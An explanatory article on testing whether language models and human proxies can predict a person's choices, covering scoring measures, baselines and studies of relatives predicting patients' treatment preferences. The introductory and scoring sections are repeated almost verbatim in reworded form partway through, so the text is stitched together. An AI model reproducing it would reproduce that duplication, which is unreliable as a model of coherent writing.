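# Testing whether AI assistants can predict what a user would choose

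## What these tests ask and how their scores are computed

An AI assistant that acts for or advises someone often has to guess what that person would want in a situation they have never discussed. Researchers in economics, psychology, medicine and computer science have started to measure how good these guesses are. They ask a language model (the kind of system behind chat assistants) to predict what a particular person would choose, then compare the prediction with an answer they treat as correct.

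Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a traveller who tells an assistant to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The assistant follows the instruction and buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveller would have refused that itinerary on sight, but never thought to rule it out. This is an example of a counterfactual preference, which is what a person would choose or want in a situation that has not occurred, or in which nobody can ask them. The target is the person whose choice someone tries to predict. A proxy is a human who predicts or decides on the target's behalf, such as a relative at a hospital bed.

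### Three readings of "what would they want?"

Suppose a researcher shows the traveller two itineraries with their prices and asks for a choice. This tests what the traveller would choose in a described situation, and the researcher can find out by recording the answer. The traveller may answer carelessly, or differently if the question is worded another way. Scoring is still straightforward, because the answer is the traveller's own and concerns the same choice as the prediction.

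Suppose the fare appears while the traveller is asleep and expires in ten minutes. The assistant has to predict what they would choose if it could ask them now. A much more serious case is the unconscious patient, whose relatives, under the standard of substituted judgment, must make the decision the patient would have made. Nobody can get the target's answer in time, so a researcher has to use a stand-in, either something the target said earlier or a healthy person's answer about an imagined illness. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026) explain in *Paediatric Preference Prediction* that critics of such predictors think people often can't tell how they will decide until they are in the situation. If the critics are right, a model can match people's forecasts of their own choices perfectly and still be wrong about the choices, and using the forecasts as the test is circular.

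Asking the user afterwards doesn't solve this problem. A traveller who wakes up to find a ticket booked can say whether they are glad of it, but Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish this from what the traveller would have decided. The booking itself may also have changed the answer. Some people come to prefer whichever option they end up with, while others would have regretted either option equally.

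On the remaining reading, the task is to predict what the person would want if better informed. The traveller might happily accept the long layover without knowing that the terminal closes overnight. Once a researcher mentions the closure, the task is again to predict a choice in a described situation, with one more fact in the description. Someone has to decide which facts count and when to stop adding them, and researchers can never interview a fully informed traveller. The closest thing to evidence is a later change of mind. Hannah Jones, a British girl with heart failure whose refusal of a transplant made the news in 2008, later accepted one, and at 18 she said she was glad to have changed her mind. Had she died after refusing, there would have been no later view to collect, so this kind of evidence comes only from decisions that people survive. Wilkinson and colleagues relay a proposal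 to try predictors first on smaller matters, such as how someone will react to exam results. That would give some evidence about a predictor's general skill, but it would not supply the missing later view in a case like Hannah's.

The scoring rules below therefore assume that the target has answered the question at some point. No formula can settle whether that answer is a fair substitute for the one that matters.

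### The usual procedure

Most tests go through the same four steps:

1. Collect evidence about the target: survey answers, an interview, past choices, or written instructions.
2. Set aside some questions that the target has answered, and hide those answers from the predictor. These are the held-out questions.
3. Give the model the evidence and have it predict the target's answer to each held-out question.
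4. Compare the predictions with the answer key, meaning the answers that the test counts as correct.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) closely follows this pattern. The researchers surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves, asking each person 500 questions that took about two and a half hours in total to answer. They then split each person's record into three files. The first contains the evidence, which includes demographics, personality scales, reasoning tests and economic games. The second is the answer key, which contains the person's answers to 88 held-out questions. Most of these replicate classic experiments on judgment, and the rest come from a study of what people would buy at given prices. The third contains the person's answers to the same 88 questions when the researchers asked them again in the final wave, at least two weeks later. A language model that receives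 the first file and answers as that person is called a digital twin.

The answer to a held-out question may still appear elsewhere in the evidence, a problem researchers call leakage. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They removed survey questions from their test that overlapped in substance with the interview or with other survey questions. Answers can also leak through a model's training data. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) raises this concern about famous experiments, whose typical results may appear in that data.

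### Scoring one question

Take ten travellers who choose between flight A, direct and more expensive, and flight B, cheap with a long layover. Eight choose A and two choose B. The simplest score is exact match:

exact match = correct predictions ÷ all predictions

If eight of ten people choose A, a predictor that predicts "A" for everyone scores 80% with no information about any of them.

Many questions ask for a rating instead of a choice, and there an exact match is a harsh test. The common alternative gives partial credit for near misses:

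accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error ÷ range of the scale)

The absolute error is the distance between the prediction and the answer, and the range is the largest possible distance on the scale. In an example from Peng and colleagues, the target answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the prediction is 6. The error is 1, the range is 6, and the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. For a question with two options, the formula reduces to exact match, so always predicting A still scores 80%.

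Predictions that use no information about the user can still score fairly high on this measure. On a 1-to-7 scale, a predictor that always says 4 is never more than three points off, so it never scores below 0.5 on anyone. Random answers scored 0.629 in the studies by Peng and colleagues, and 59% on the held-out questions of Toubia and colleagues. A score of 0.70 is therefore closer to chance than it seems to a reader who assumes that random answers would score zero or 0.5.

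Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects exact match for agreement that would arise anyway:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of A among the predictions times the share of A among the answers, plus the same product for B. For "always A", this is 1.0 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8. Observed agreement is also 0.8, so kappa is zero. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means the predictor did worse than chance.

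Chance agreement is also the average score a predictor would get if someone randomly reassigned its ten predictions among the ten travellers. "Always A" would score the same after this shuffle because all its predictions are identical, but a predictor that uses real information about individuals should score much lower. The wrong-user control applies the same principle, in that the researcher gives the model another person's history instead of the target's and measures how far accuracy drops.

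Here are four predictors for the same ten travellers:

| Predictor | Who gets the prediction "B" | Exact match | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | nobody | 80% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Guesser | one B-chooser, one A-chooser | 80% | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Age rule | all four retirees, who include both B-choosers | 80% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Reader of past bookings | both B-choosers, one A-chooser | 90% | 0.62 | 0.74 |

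Three of the four tie on exact match, but they are not equally useful for spotting the two travellers who like cheap tickets. "Always A" misses both, while the age rule finds both but also makes two wrong bookings for other retirees.

One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how lopsided the answers are. The guesser's 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.38 when both answers and predictions split eight to two, but it would give 0.60 if both split five to five. This makes kappas from different questions hard to compare, so it helps to have the raw agreement as well.

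### Baselines

A score means little until one knows what a predictor could get with less information. Three baselines do most of the work here.

The majority baseline is the score from predicting the most common answer for every target. On rating scales, the equivalent is to predict the average answer to each question. The majority baseline can be high. In Park and colleagues' test on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, random guessing matched 35% of answers, while always choosing the sample's most common answer matched 59.3%.

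This baseline arguably has an unfair advantage because it uses other people's answers to the question being tested, which the model doesn't see. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, report that another research group left out majority baselines for this reason. They reply that the answers exist in a test, so anyone can make the comparison. That seems right to me for measurement, but less convincing for choosing a tool when no survey exists. In either case, the calculation must exclude the target's own answer, so Ahn and colleagues average only the other participants' answers.

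## What these tests ask and how their scores are computed

An AI assistant that acts for someone or advises them often has to guess what that person would want in a situation the two haven't discussed. Researchers in economics, psychology, medicine and computer science have started to measure how accurate these guesses are. They ask a language model (the kind of system behind chat assistants) to predict what a particular person would choose, then compare the prediction with an answer they treat as correct.

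*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) describes a traveller who tells an assistant to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The assistant follows the instruction and buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveller would have refused that itinerary if shown it, but never thought to rule it out. This refusal is an example of a counterfactual preference, which is what a person would choose or want in a situation that has not occurred, or in which nobody can ask them. The target is the person whose choice someone tries to predict. A proxy is a human who predicts or decides on the target's behalf, such as a hospital patient's relative.

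### Three readings of "what would they want?"

Suppose a researcher describes two itineraries to the traveller, with their prices, and asks which one they would choose. The assistant predicts the choice, and the researcher compares that prediction with the traveller's answer. The traveller may answer carelessly, or differently if the question is reworded. Scoring is still straightforward, because the traveller gives the answer themselves and it concerns the same choice the assistant predicted.

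Now suppose the fare appears while the traveller is asleep and expires in ten minutes. The assistant has to predict what the traveller would choose if it could ask them now. Relatives of an unconscious patient face a much graver version of this problem, because the standard of substituted judgment directs them to make the decision the patient would have made. In both cases, nobody can collect the target's answer when the decision is made, so a researcher has to use a stand-in, either something the target said earlier or a healthy person's answer about an imagined illness. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) describes an objection from critics of preference predictors, who argue that people often can't tell how they will decide until they are in the circumstances. If they are right, a model can match people's forecasts of their own choices perfectly and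 still be wrong about the choices, and a test that uses those forecasts as its standard is circular.

Asking the user afterwards doesn't solve this. If an assistant books a ticket while a traveller is asleep, the traveller can later say whether they are glad of it, but Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish that from what the traveller would have decided. The booking itself may also have changed the answer. Some people come to prefer whatever option they end up with, and others would have regretted either option equally.

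Under the remaining reading, the assistant must predict what the person would want if better informed. The traveller might happily accept the long layover without knowing that the terminal closes overnight. Once a researcher mentions the closure, the task again becomes predicting a choice in a described situation, with one more fact in the description. Someone has to decide which facts count and when to stop adding them, and no fully informed traveller is available to interview.

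The closest thing to evidence is a later change of mind. Hannah Jones, a British girl whose refusal of a heart transplant made the news in 2008, later accepted one, and at 18 she said she was glad she had changed her mind. If she had died after refusing, nobody could have asked her again, so this kind of evidence comes only from decisions that people survive. Wilkinson and colleagues relay a proposal to try predictors first on smaller matters, such as how someone will react to exam results. That would give some evidence about a predictor's general skill, but it wouldn't show whether a patient who refused treatment and died would have changed their mind.

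The scoring rules below therefore assume that the target has answered the question at some point. No formula can determine whether that answer is a fair substitute for the one that matters.

### The usual procedure

Most tests go through the same four steps:

1. Collect evidence about the target: survey answers, an interview, past choices, or written instructions.
2. Set aside some questions that the target has answered, and hide those answers from the predictor. These are the held-out questions.
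3. Give the model the evidence and have it predict the target's answer to each held-out question.
4. Compare the predictions with the answer key, meaning the answers that the test counts as correct.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) followed this pattern closely in *Twin-2K-500*. They surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves, asking each person 500 questions over a total of about two and a half hours. They then split each person's record into three files. The first holds the evidence, which consists of demographics, personality scales, tests of reasoning and economic games. The second is the answer key, which holds the person's answers to 88 held-out questions taken from replications of classic experiments on judgment and from a study of what people would buy at given prices. The third holds the person's answers to the same questions in the final wave, some weeks later. A digital twin is a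 language model that receives the evidence file and answers as that person.

The answer to a held-out question may still appear elsewhere in the evidence, a problem researchers call leakage. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They removed survey questions from their test that overlapped in substance with the interview or with other survey questions. Answers can also leak through a model's training data. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) raise this concern about well-known experiments, whose typical results a model may have learned in training.

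### Scoring one question

Take ten travellers who choose between flight A, direct and more expensive, and flight B, cheap with a long layover. Eight choose A and two choose B. The simplest score is exact match:

exact match = correct predictions ÷ all predictions

If eight out of ten people choose A, a predictor that always answers "A" scores 80% without any information about any of them.

Many questions ask for a rating instead of a choice, and there exact match is a harsh test. The common alternative gives partial credit for near misses:

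accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error ÷ range of the scale)

The absolute error is the distance between the prediction and the answer, and the range is the largest distance the scale allows. In an example from Peng and colleagues, the target answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the prediction is 6. The error is 1, the range is 6, and the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. For a question with two options, the formula reduces to exact match, so always predicting A still scores 80%.

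This measure gives fairly high scores even to uninformed predictions. On a 1-to-7 scale, a predictor that always says 4 is at most three points off, so it never scores below 0.5 on anyone. Random answers scored 0.629 in Peng and colleagues' studies and 59% on Toubia and colleagues' held-out questions. A reader who assumes that guessing scores zero will therefore badly overestimate how good a score of 0.70 is.

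Cohen's kappa (after the psychologist Jacob Cohen) corrects exact match for agreement that would arise anyway:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of A among the predictions times the share of A among the answers, plus the same product for B. For "always A", that is 1.0 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8. Observed agreement is also 0.8, so kappa is zero. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means the predictor did worse than chance.

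Chance agreement is also the average score a predictor would get if someone shuffled its ten predictions among the ten travellers at random. "Always A" would score the same after the shuffle because all its predictions are alike, but a predictor that uses real information about individuals should score much lower. The wrong-user control uses the same principle. The researcher gives the model another person's history in place of the target's and measures how far accuracy drops.

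Here are four predictors for the same ten travellers:

| Predictor | Who gets the prediction "B" | Exact match | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | nobody | 80% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Guesser | one B-chooser, one A-chooser | 80% | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Age rule | all four retirees, who include both B-choosers | 80% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Reader of past bookings | both B-choosers, one A-chooser | 90% | 0.62 | 0.74 |

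Three of the four have the same exact-match score, but they are not equally useful for spotting the two travellers who like cheap tickets. "Always A" misses both, while the age rule finds both but makes two wrong bookings for other retirees.

Kappa depends on how lopsided the answers are. The guesser's 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.38 when answers and predictions both split eight to two, but it would give 0.60 if both split five to five. This makes kappas from different questions hard to compare, so it helps to have the raw agreement as well.

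### Baselines

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a predictor could score with less information. The majority baseline is the score from giving every target the most common answer. For rating scales, the equivalent baseline uses the average answer to each question. The majority baseline can be high. Park and colleagues used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Random guessing matched 35% of the answers, and the sample's most common answer matched 59.3%.

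One can object that this baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses other people's answers to the test question, which the model doesn't see. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, report that another research group left out majority baselines for this reason. Ahn and colleagues reply that anyone can make the comparison in a test, because the answers exist. This seems right for measurement, since the baseline shows how much of a score can be achieved without knowing the target. The reply is less convincing if the aim is to choose a tool for questions that nobody has surveyed. In either case, the baseline must exclude the target's own answer, and Ahn and colleagues calculate each average from other participants only.

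The no-information baseline avoids the objection because it is the score the same model gets when it receives the question but no information about the target. With the ten travellers, a model that infers from its training data that people hate layovers will answer "A" every time and score 80%. If it infers instead that most people are bargain hunters, it will answer "B" every time and score 20%. This baseline can therefore fall well below the majority baseline, and a model whose score rises a lot with personal information may only be learning what people in general prefer.

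For the demographics-only baseline, the model receives facts such as age, sex and education, though the list varies between studies. Peng and colleagues used 14 facts, including political party and ideology, which are close to being opinions. Some researchers build the baseline without a language model. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) uses a lookup by demographics, which matched 58.9% of answers on its General Social Survey questions. A lookup shows how well simple statistics can predict answers from demographics. To isolate what the rest of the evidence adds, researchers can give the same model only the demographics. If the age rule in the table stands for demographics, adding past bookings raises exact match by ten points and kappa from 0.55 to 0.74.

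### The test-retest ceiling

People don't always repeat themselves. Ask the ten travellers again a month later, and perhaps nine give the same answer. Researchers treat this 90% as the test-retest ceiling, on the view that no predictor should have to match a target better than the target does, and they often report a ratio:

relative accuracy = accuracy ÷ test-retest agreement

"Always A" scores 80 ÷ 90, or 89%, even though it can't tell any of the ten people apart. The same thing happens with real data. In the survey by Park and colleagues, always guessing the most common answer reaches 75% of the participants' own two-week consistency (59.3 ÷ 79.5). On the data of Toubia and colleagues, random guessing reaches 72% of the participants' consistency, and Ahn and colleagues calculate that the average answer reaches 92.6%. Subtracting the majority baseline from both the predictor's accuracy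 and the participants' consistency before dividing removes most of this inflation. "Always A" then scores (80 − 80) ÷ (90 − 80), which is zero.

The word "ceiling" is also slightly inaccurate, because a predictor can score above it. Suppose each traveller chooses between two options, picking a settled favourite 90% of the time and the other option by mistake 10% of the time. Two answers from the same person would both be the favourite 81% of the time and both be mistakes 1% of the time, so retest agreement would be 82%. A predictor that gets every favourite right would match 90% of answers, which is about 110% of the "ceiling". It can beat retest agreement because the retest answers include mistakes that a good predictor can avoid.

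### Across questions or across targets

Many studies report a correlation, which measures whether two lists of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For predictions x and answers y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, the usual formula is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

When a test has several targets and several questions, a researcher can correlate predictions with answers across all the questions for one target, or across all the targets for one question. The two results can be very different.

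In this invented table, three travellers rate four statements from 1 to 7. The "average predictor" uses the averages from a large survey of other travellers as its predictions for everyone. The "ranker" makes separate predictions for each person.

| Statement | Ruth | Omar | Lena | Average predictor, for all three | Ranker, for Ruth / Omar / Lena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I prefer direct flights | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 / 4 / 3 |
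| I pay extra for legroom | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 / 6 / 4 |
| I want a window seat | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 2 / 3 / 4 |
| I accept a night in an airport | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 / 3 / 5 |

Across questions, the average predictor correlates 0.93 with Ruth, 0.93 with Omar and 0.80 with Lena. These correlations are high because nearly everyone likes direct flights and almost nobody likes sleeping in airports. Its accuracy, calculated from the mean absolute error, is 0.89. Across targets, its correlation can't be computed. For direct flights, it predicts 6 for all three people, so its predictions don't vary and the formula divides by zero. The rank correlation in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) is undefined in the same situation, and Peng and colleagues enter such cases as zero.

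The ranker puts the three travellers in the right order on every statement, so its correlation across targets is 1. But each of its predictions is two points off, so its accuracy is only 0.67. Its correlations across questions are 0.22, 0.22 and −0.45. On both of these measures, it scores far worse than a predictor with no information about Ruth.

The right measure depends on what the predictions are for. The average predictor is good enough for a researcher who needs to know which statements are popular. An assistant that books for Ruth needs to know how her answer to a particular question differs from other people's. Predicting this is called differential accuracy, as opposed to stereotype accuracy, which comes from knowing how people in general answer. Correlation across questions can be high without any differential accuracy. Peng and colleagues point this out when they compare their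 correlations, computed across participants, with the much higher ones that Park and colleagues had earlier computed across questions. The problem seems widespread. In a review of 77 papers on language models as stand-ins for people, Ahn and colleagues found six that applied such predictions and compared them with each participant's answers to several questions. All six averaged an error or agreement measure, and none reported how the average answer would have scored.

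Ahn and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the average human answer to each question from both the answer and the prediction, then compute one squared correlation over all pairs of person and question. The average predictor's deviations are then all zero, so it scores 0. The ranker scores 0.14 because its wrong levels still count against it. Subtracting the ranker's own average prediction for each question from its predictions instead would raise its score to 1. Ahn and colleagues report both variants.

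The highest score a predictor can reach depends on the measure. Ahn and colleagues estimate that, in the repeated answers Toubia's group collected, 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations from the average is stable between occasions and the rest is noise. If the noise is unrelated to the predictions, no predictor could explain more than 61.2% of the variance. A person's own earlier answer would explain about 37%, because it also contains noise.

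## Relatives predicting patients' treatment choices

Medical researchers ran tests of this kind on people long before anyone ran them on language models. When a patient can't make decisions and has left no clear instructions, doctors turn to a proxy, whom medical writers usually call a surrogate. If the patient hasn't named one in advance, the law in many places gives the role to the nearest relative. *Surrogate Decision Making* (Frey, Hertwig and Herzog, 2014) lists the usual order as spouse, adult children, parents and then adult siblings. The proxy is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. A daughter who would never accept dialysis herself should still agree to it for her father if he would have agreed.

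Patients often leave no written instructions. Frey and colleagues cite a study of 16,678 Americans who had died, only 10% of whom had a living will (a document that lists the treatments someone would want or refuse). In other studies the share was as high as 71%, depending on whom the researchers asked.

Patients in a coma can't confirm whether a prediction is right, so researchers recruit people who can, describe an imagined illness to them, and ask whether they would want a particular treatment. A relative hears the same description separately and predicts the patient's answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, reproduce a typical scenario. A stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks recovery is unlikely. The participants are asked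 whether doctors should try to revive the patient if their heart stops. As with the ten travellers, researchers score the prediction by exact match on a held-out question. The relative relies on what they have learned from years of knowing the patient.

### The 2006 review and the studies since

The same three researchers had pooled the evidence a year earlier in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). They found 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. The proxies predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. More than 90% of the scenarios concerned a treatment needed to save the patient's life or keep them alive.

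Howard and colleagues compare accuracies of 54% to 68% from studies like these with the 50% expected from random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat, because always predicting the most common answer scores above 50% whenever patients' answers are unevenly split.

Accuracy also differs widely between scenarios, which the pooled figure does not show. Frey and colleagues gave 64 Swiss families 24 scenarios, which combined eight states of health with three possible complications. One randomly chosen member of each family answered as the patient, and the others predicted that person's answers. The predictions were right 85% of the time in scenarios where more than two thirds of the patients wanted treatment. They were right 70% of the time where more than two thirds refused it, and 60% of the time where opinion was more evenly divided.

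The drop from 85% to 70% is probably due to a tendency to predict treatment when in doubt. Frey and colleagues simulated a vote in each family and tried both ways of breaking ties. When ties counted as "treat", the votes predicted treatment in 81% of cases, although the patients wanted it in only 53%, and 64% of the predictions were correct. Changing only the tie-breaking rule, so that ties counted as "don't treat", lowered the share of cases with predicted treatment to 50% and raised accuracy to 71%.

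Frey and colleagues also estimated how well each method distinguished patients who wanted treatment from those who didn't, apart from any general tendency to predict "yes". Across all 24 scenarios, every method did better than chance. But a relative could do that just by knowing that most people want treatment if their kidneys fail and few want it if they have a severe brain tumour. This general knowledge helps least in the eight scenarios where opinion was divided. In those, a proxy deciding alone was not clearly better than chance, and only families who discussed the case or voted were.

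Later reviews report similar accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies that included patients or scenarios with cognitive impairment. Median accuracy was 71%, and about half of the studies fell between 64% and 75%. The median combines different tasks, since some studies asked about resuscitation or feeding tubes and others about residential care or how much the patient valued not depending on others' help. Clayton and colleagues found no literature that judged whether 71% is high or low, and this seems hard to judge without the majority baseline for the same questions. In June 2026, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues) still cited an error rate between one third and one half.

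### Choosing the proxy and talking beforehand

The 2006 review found that relatives did not predict better when the patient had picked them or had talked with them about dying. In the Swiss families, the proxy the patient picked was right 68% of the time, the proxy the law would have assigned was right 70%, and a family member drawn at random would have been right 67%. The chosen and legal proxies were the same person in 41% of families, which limits how far their scores could differ.

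The evidence on discussion is less uniform. Clayton and colleagues list five articles in which some form of planning or conversation was associated with better predictions. In one, a 1998 study by Sulmasy of 300 pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had talked with the proxy in detail about care at the end of life. But the odds were also 1.73 times as high when the patient had finished high school, and 1.48 times as high when the proxy did not attend church or temple. Families who discuss death differ from other families in many ways, so we can't conclude from a correlation that the discussion improved the predictions.

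Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, ran a randomized trial to test the common assumption that written instructions help a proxy understand what the patient wants. Some proxies read instructions that the patient had filled in, some also discussed them with the patient, and a control group did neither. Neither the document nor the discussion made the predictions more accurate. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the trial assigned the discussions at random.

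Some experiments, however, have improved proxies' predictions. In a 1997 study by Matheis-Kraft of 60 pairs, proxies predicted better after listening to the patient talk about their values. In a 2009 study by Volandes, all the proxies who saw a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with 33% of those who only heard a description. That study had just 14 pairs and offered only three kinds of care. Proxies may also have learned from the video what advanced dementia is like, rather than anything about the person whose choice they were predicting.

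Conversation seems to make relatives more confident in their predictions. In Moorman's 2008 study of 2,750 pairs, conversation was associated with fewer proxies saying they were uncertain, but no kind of planning was associated with fewer errors. *I Wish I Knew*, a paper on older couples, draws the same conclusion from earlier work. This could be a problem because a doctor who hears a confident relative has no way to check whether the confidence is justified.

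### The acute stroke study

Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (the same main title as the 2006 review), interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department and the relatives or friends accompanying them, who served as proxies. None of the patients was having a stroke, but the researchers asked each patient, and then each proxy, to make four treatment decisions about an imagined one. The first was between tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, and no treatment. The second was between tPA and a procedure to remove the clot. The other two were between tPA and joining a trial of an experimental treatment. In the standard trial, patients had a fixed 50:50 chance of getting each treatment, while in the adaptive trial the odds shifted towards whichever treatment was doing better.

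Over the four decisions, 76.5% of the answers matched. Bryant and colleagues don't report a majority baseline, but it follows from their counts:

| Decision | Patients' most common answer | Pairs that agreed | Majority baseline | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | tPA (195 of 200) | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| tPA or clot removal | tPA (181 of 200) | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| tPA or standard trial | tPA (157 of 200) | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
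| tPA or adaptive trial | trial (116 of 200) | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

Predicting the most common answer for every patient would have been right 81% of the time on average, and right more often than the proxies were on all four decisions.

The first row has the highest agreement and still a very low kappa. In 191 pairs, both people wanted tPA, and in one pair both refused it. In four pairs only the patient wanted it, and in another four only the proxy did. Observed agreement is therefore (191 + 1) ÷ 200, or 0.96. To get chance agreement, note that 195 of the 200 patients said yes, which is 97.5%, and so did 195 of the proxies. If someone shuffled the proxies among the patients, both would say yes in 0.975 × 0.975 = 0.9506 of pairs, and both would say no in 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.0006. Together this makes about 0.951. The formula then gives:

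kappa = (0.96 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

The average stranger would have agreed with the patient 95.1% of the time, and the patient's own companion agreed less than one percentage point more often. Five patients refused tPA, and their companions predicted this for only one of them.

Bryant and colleagues don't think kappa is a fair measure here. They describe a "kappa paradox", in which lopsided answers produce a low kappa even though nearly everyone agrees, and they prefer a statistic called Gwet's AC1. When answers are lopsided, AC1 uses a low estimate of chance agreement, about 0.05 in the first scenario compared with 0.95 for kappa. The proxies then score 0.96, but answering "yes" for every patient would score about 0.97 on the same data. AC1 is a reasonable summary of how often pairs agree, which may be all that matters to a doctor who only wants to avoid mistakes about tPA, but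 it can't show whether the proxies knew anything about the particular patient.

A better objection to the kappa of 0.18 is that it rests on very few people. Only five patients refused, and the proxies correctly identified one of them. If the same number of proxies had said no but had identified two of the five, kappa would have been 0.38. If they had identified none, it would have been −0.03. With so few refusals, the first scenario can hardly distinguish good proxies from bad ones. The adaptive trial is a better test, because 58% of patients wanted to join it and 42% didn't. In that scenario, the proxies did slightly worse than a coin flip, although they rated their certainty about the patient's choice at 7.5 out of 10 on average.

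The design may have lowered the scores. The proxies heard the scenarios in the same words as the patients, and then rated how certain they were that the patient had chosen the same option. Some may have answered for themselves instead of predicting. The adaptive trial was also hard to explain, and patients who didn't fully understand it may have given answers that their relatives couldn't have predicted. Even allowing for both problems, the 96% isn't evidence that the proxies knew the patients' preferences, since nearly all patients and proxies wanted the standard drug.

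### Relatives against the majority answer

Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000), in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, asked 401 outpatients aged 65 or older about four treatments in each of nine illness scenarios. They compared the predictions of the patients' chosen proxies with those of a simple model that predicted the most common answer for every patient. The proxies were no more accurate than the model. Frey and colleagues give the averages as 74% for the proxies and 75% for the model.

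*Predicting Elderly Outpatients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time* (Houts, Smucker and colleagues, 2002) followed healthy outpatients and their proxies for two years and asked them about the same treatments and scenarios three times. In this study, the majority model was more accurate than the proxies. Even the version based on the first round of answers was more accurate than the proxies' new predictions two years later. Adding facts such as age and sex didn't change that result.

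The model won a comparison limited to the questions it covered. The original version contained only 27 of the 36 possible items (four treatments in nine scenarios), because an item had to pass a threshold to be included. The threshold probably selected questions with a clear majority answer, so the model was tested on the questions that suited it best. It could not help a family facing one of the other nine. The model also went out of date. After two years, four of the 27 items no longer qualified and five new ones did, and every change in the most common answers was towards refusing treatment.

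The objection from the previous section also applies here, because a majority model is built from other patients' answers to the same questions used in the test, which relatives haven't seen. Shalowitz and colleagues (2007) largely avoided this problem by basing their rule on opinion polls and surveys of the general public. In one of these, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise.

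The researchers applied this rule to scenarios from the studies in their earlier review. Although the rule uses no information about the individual patient, it was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the proxies on the same scenarios. The proxies' score is ten points above their average in the review, probably because the researchers left out scenarios that the polls didn't cover, and the remaining ones were easier. Many scenarios gave no percentages, so the researchers had to interpret vague wording. For example, they counted "unlikely" to recover as a prediction of refusal.

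Relatives may still know something about the patient. As in the example of the ten travellers, a predictor can be only as accurate as guessing the majority's choice for everyone, yet still identify some of the people who chose differently. To find such knowledge, researchers have to look at the patients who departed from the majority. In the stroke study, proxies correctly predicted few of these patients' choices: 2 of the 19 who wanted clot removal and 9 of the 43 who wanted the standard trial.

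Relatives may also be right for reasons unrelated to knowing the patient. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) found in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* that people in couples tend to predict that their partner would choose as they would. Majority answers also predicted patients' choices well, which encouraged proposals for statistical and later AI predictors of patients' preferences.

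### How often patients change their own answers

Some of the relatives' errors may occur because patients' preferences change. If a patient would give a different answer next month, a relative who predicted that answer is counted as wrong today. *Stability of end-of-life preferences* (Auriemma and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies that had asked people about their preferences more than once. Twenty-four of these had enough data to calculate the share of preferences that stayed the same, or the share of people whose preferences did. In 17 of the 24, that share was above 70%.

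Writers often summarize such findings as a single number or range. Prince and colleagues mention research in which only 70% of preferences were stable, and Kim (2014), in *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons*, gives a range of 60% to 80%. He argues that nobody could validate a predictor of patients' preferences beyond this limit. In the Auriemma review, though, most studies found that more than 70% of preferences were stable, and some found a much higher share. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) reports that 86% of 85 older people in Granada did not change their preferences over 18 months.

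These percentages need the same correction as the relatives' scores. If each person had an independent 85% chance of accepting a treatment each time they were asked, about 74% would give the same answer twice (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15). So when most people choose the same option, high stability is weak evidence that individuals hold settled views.

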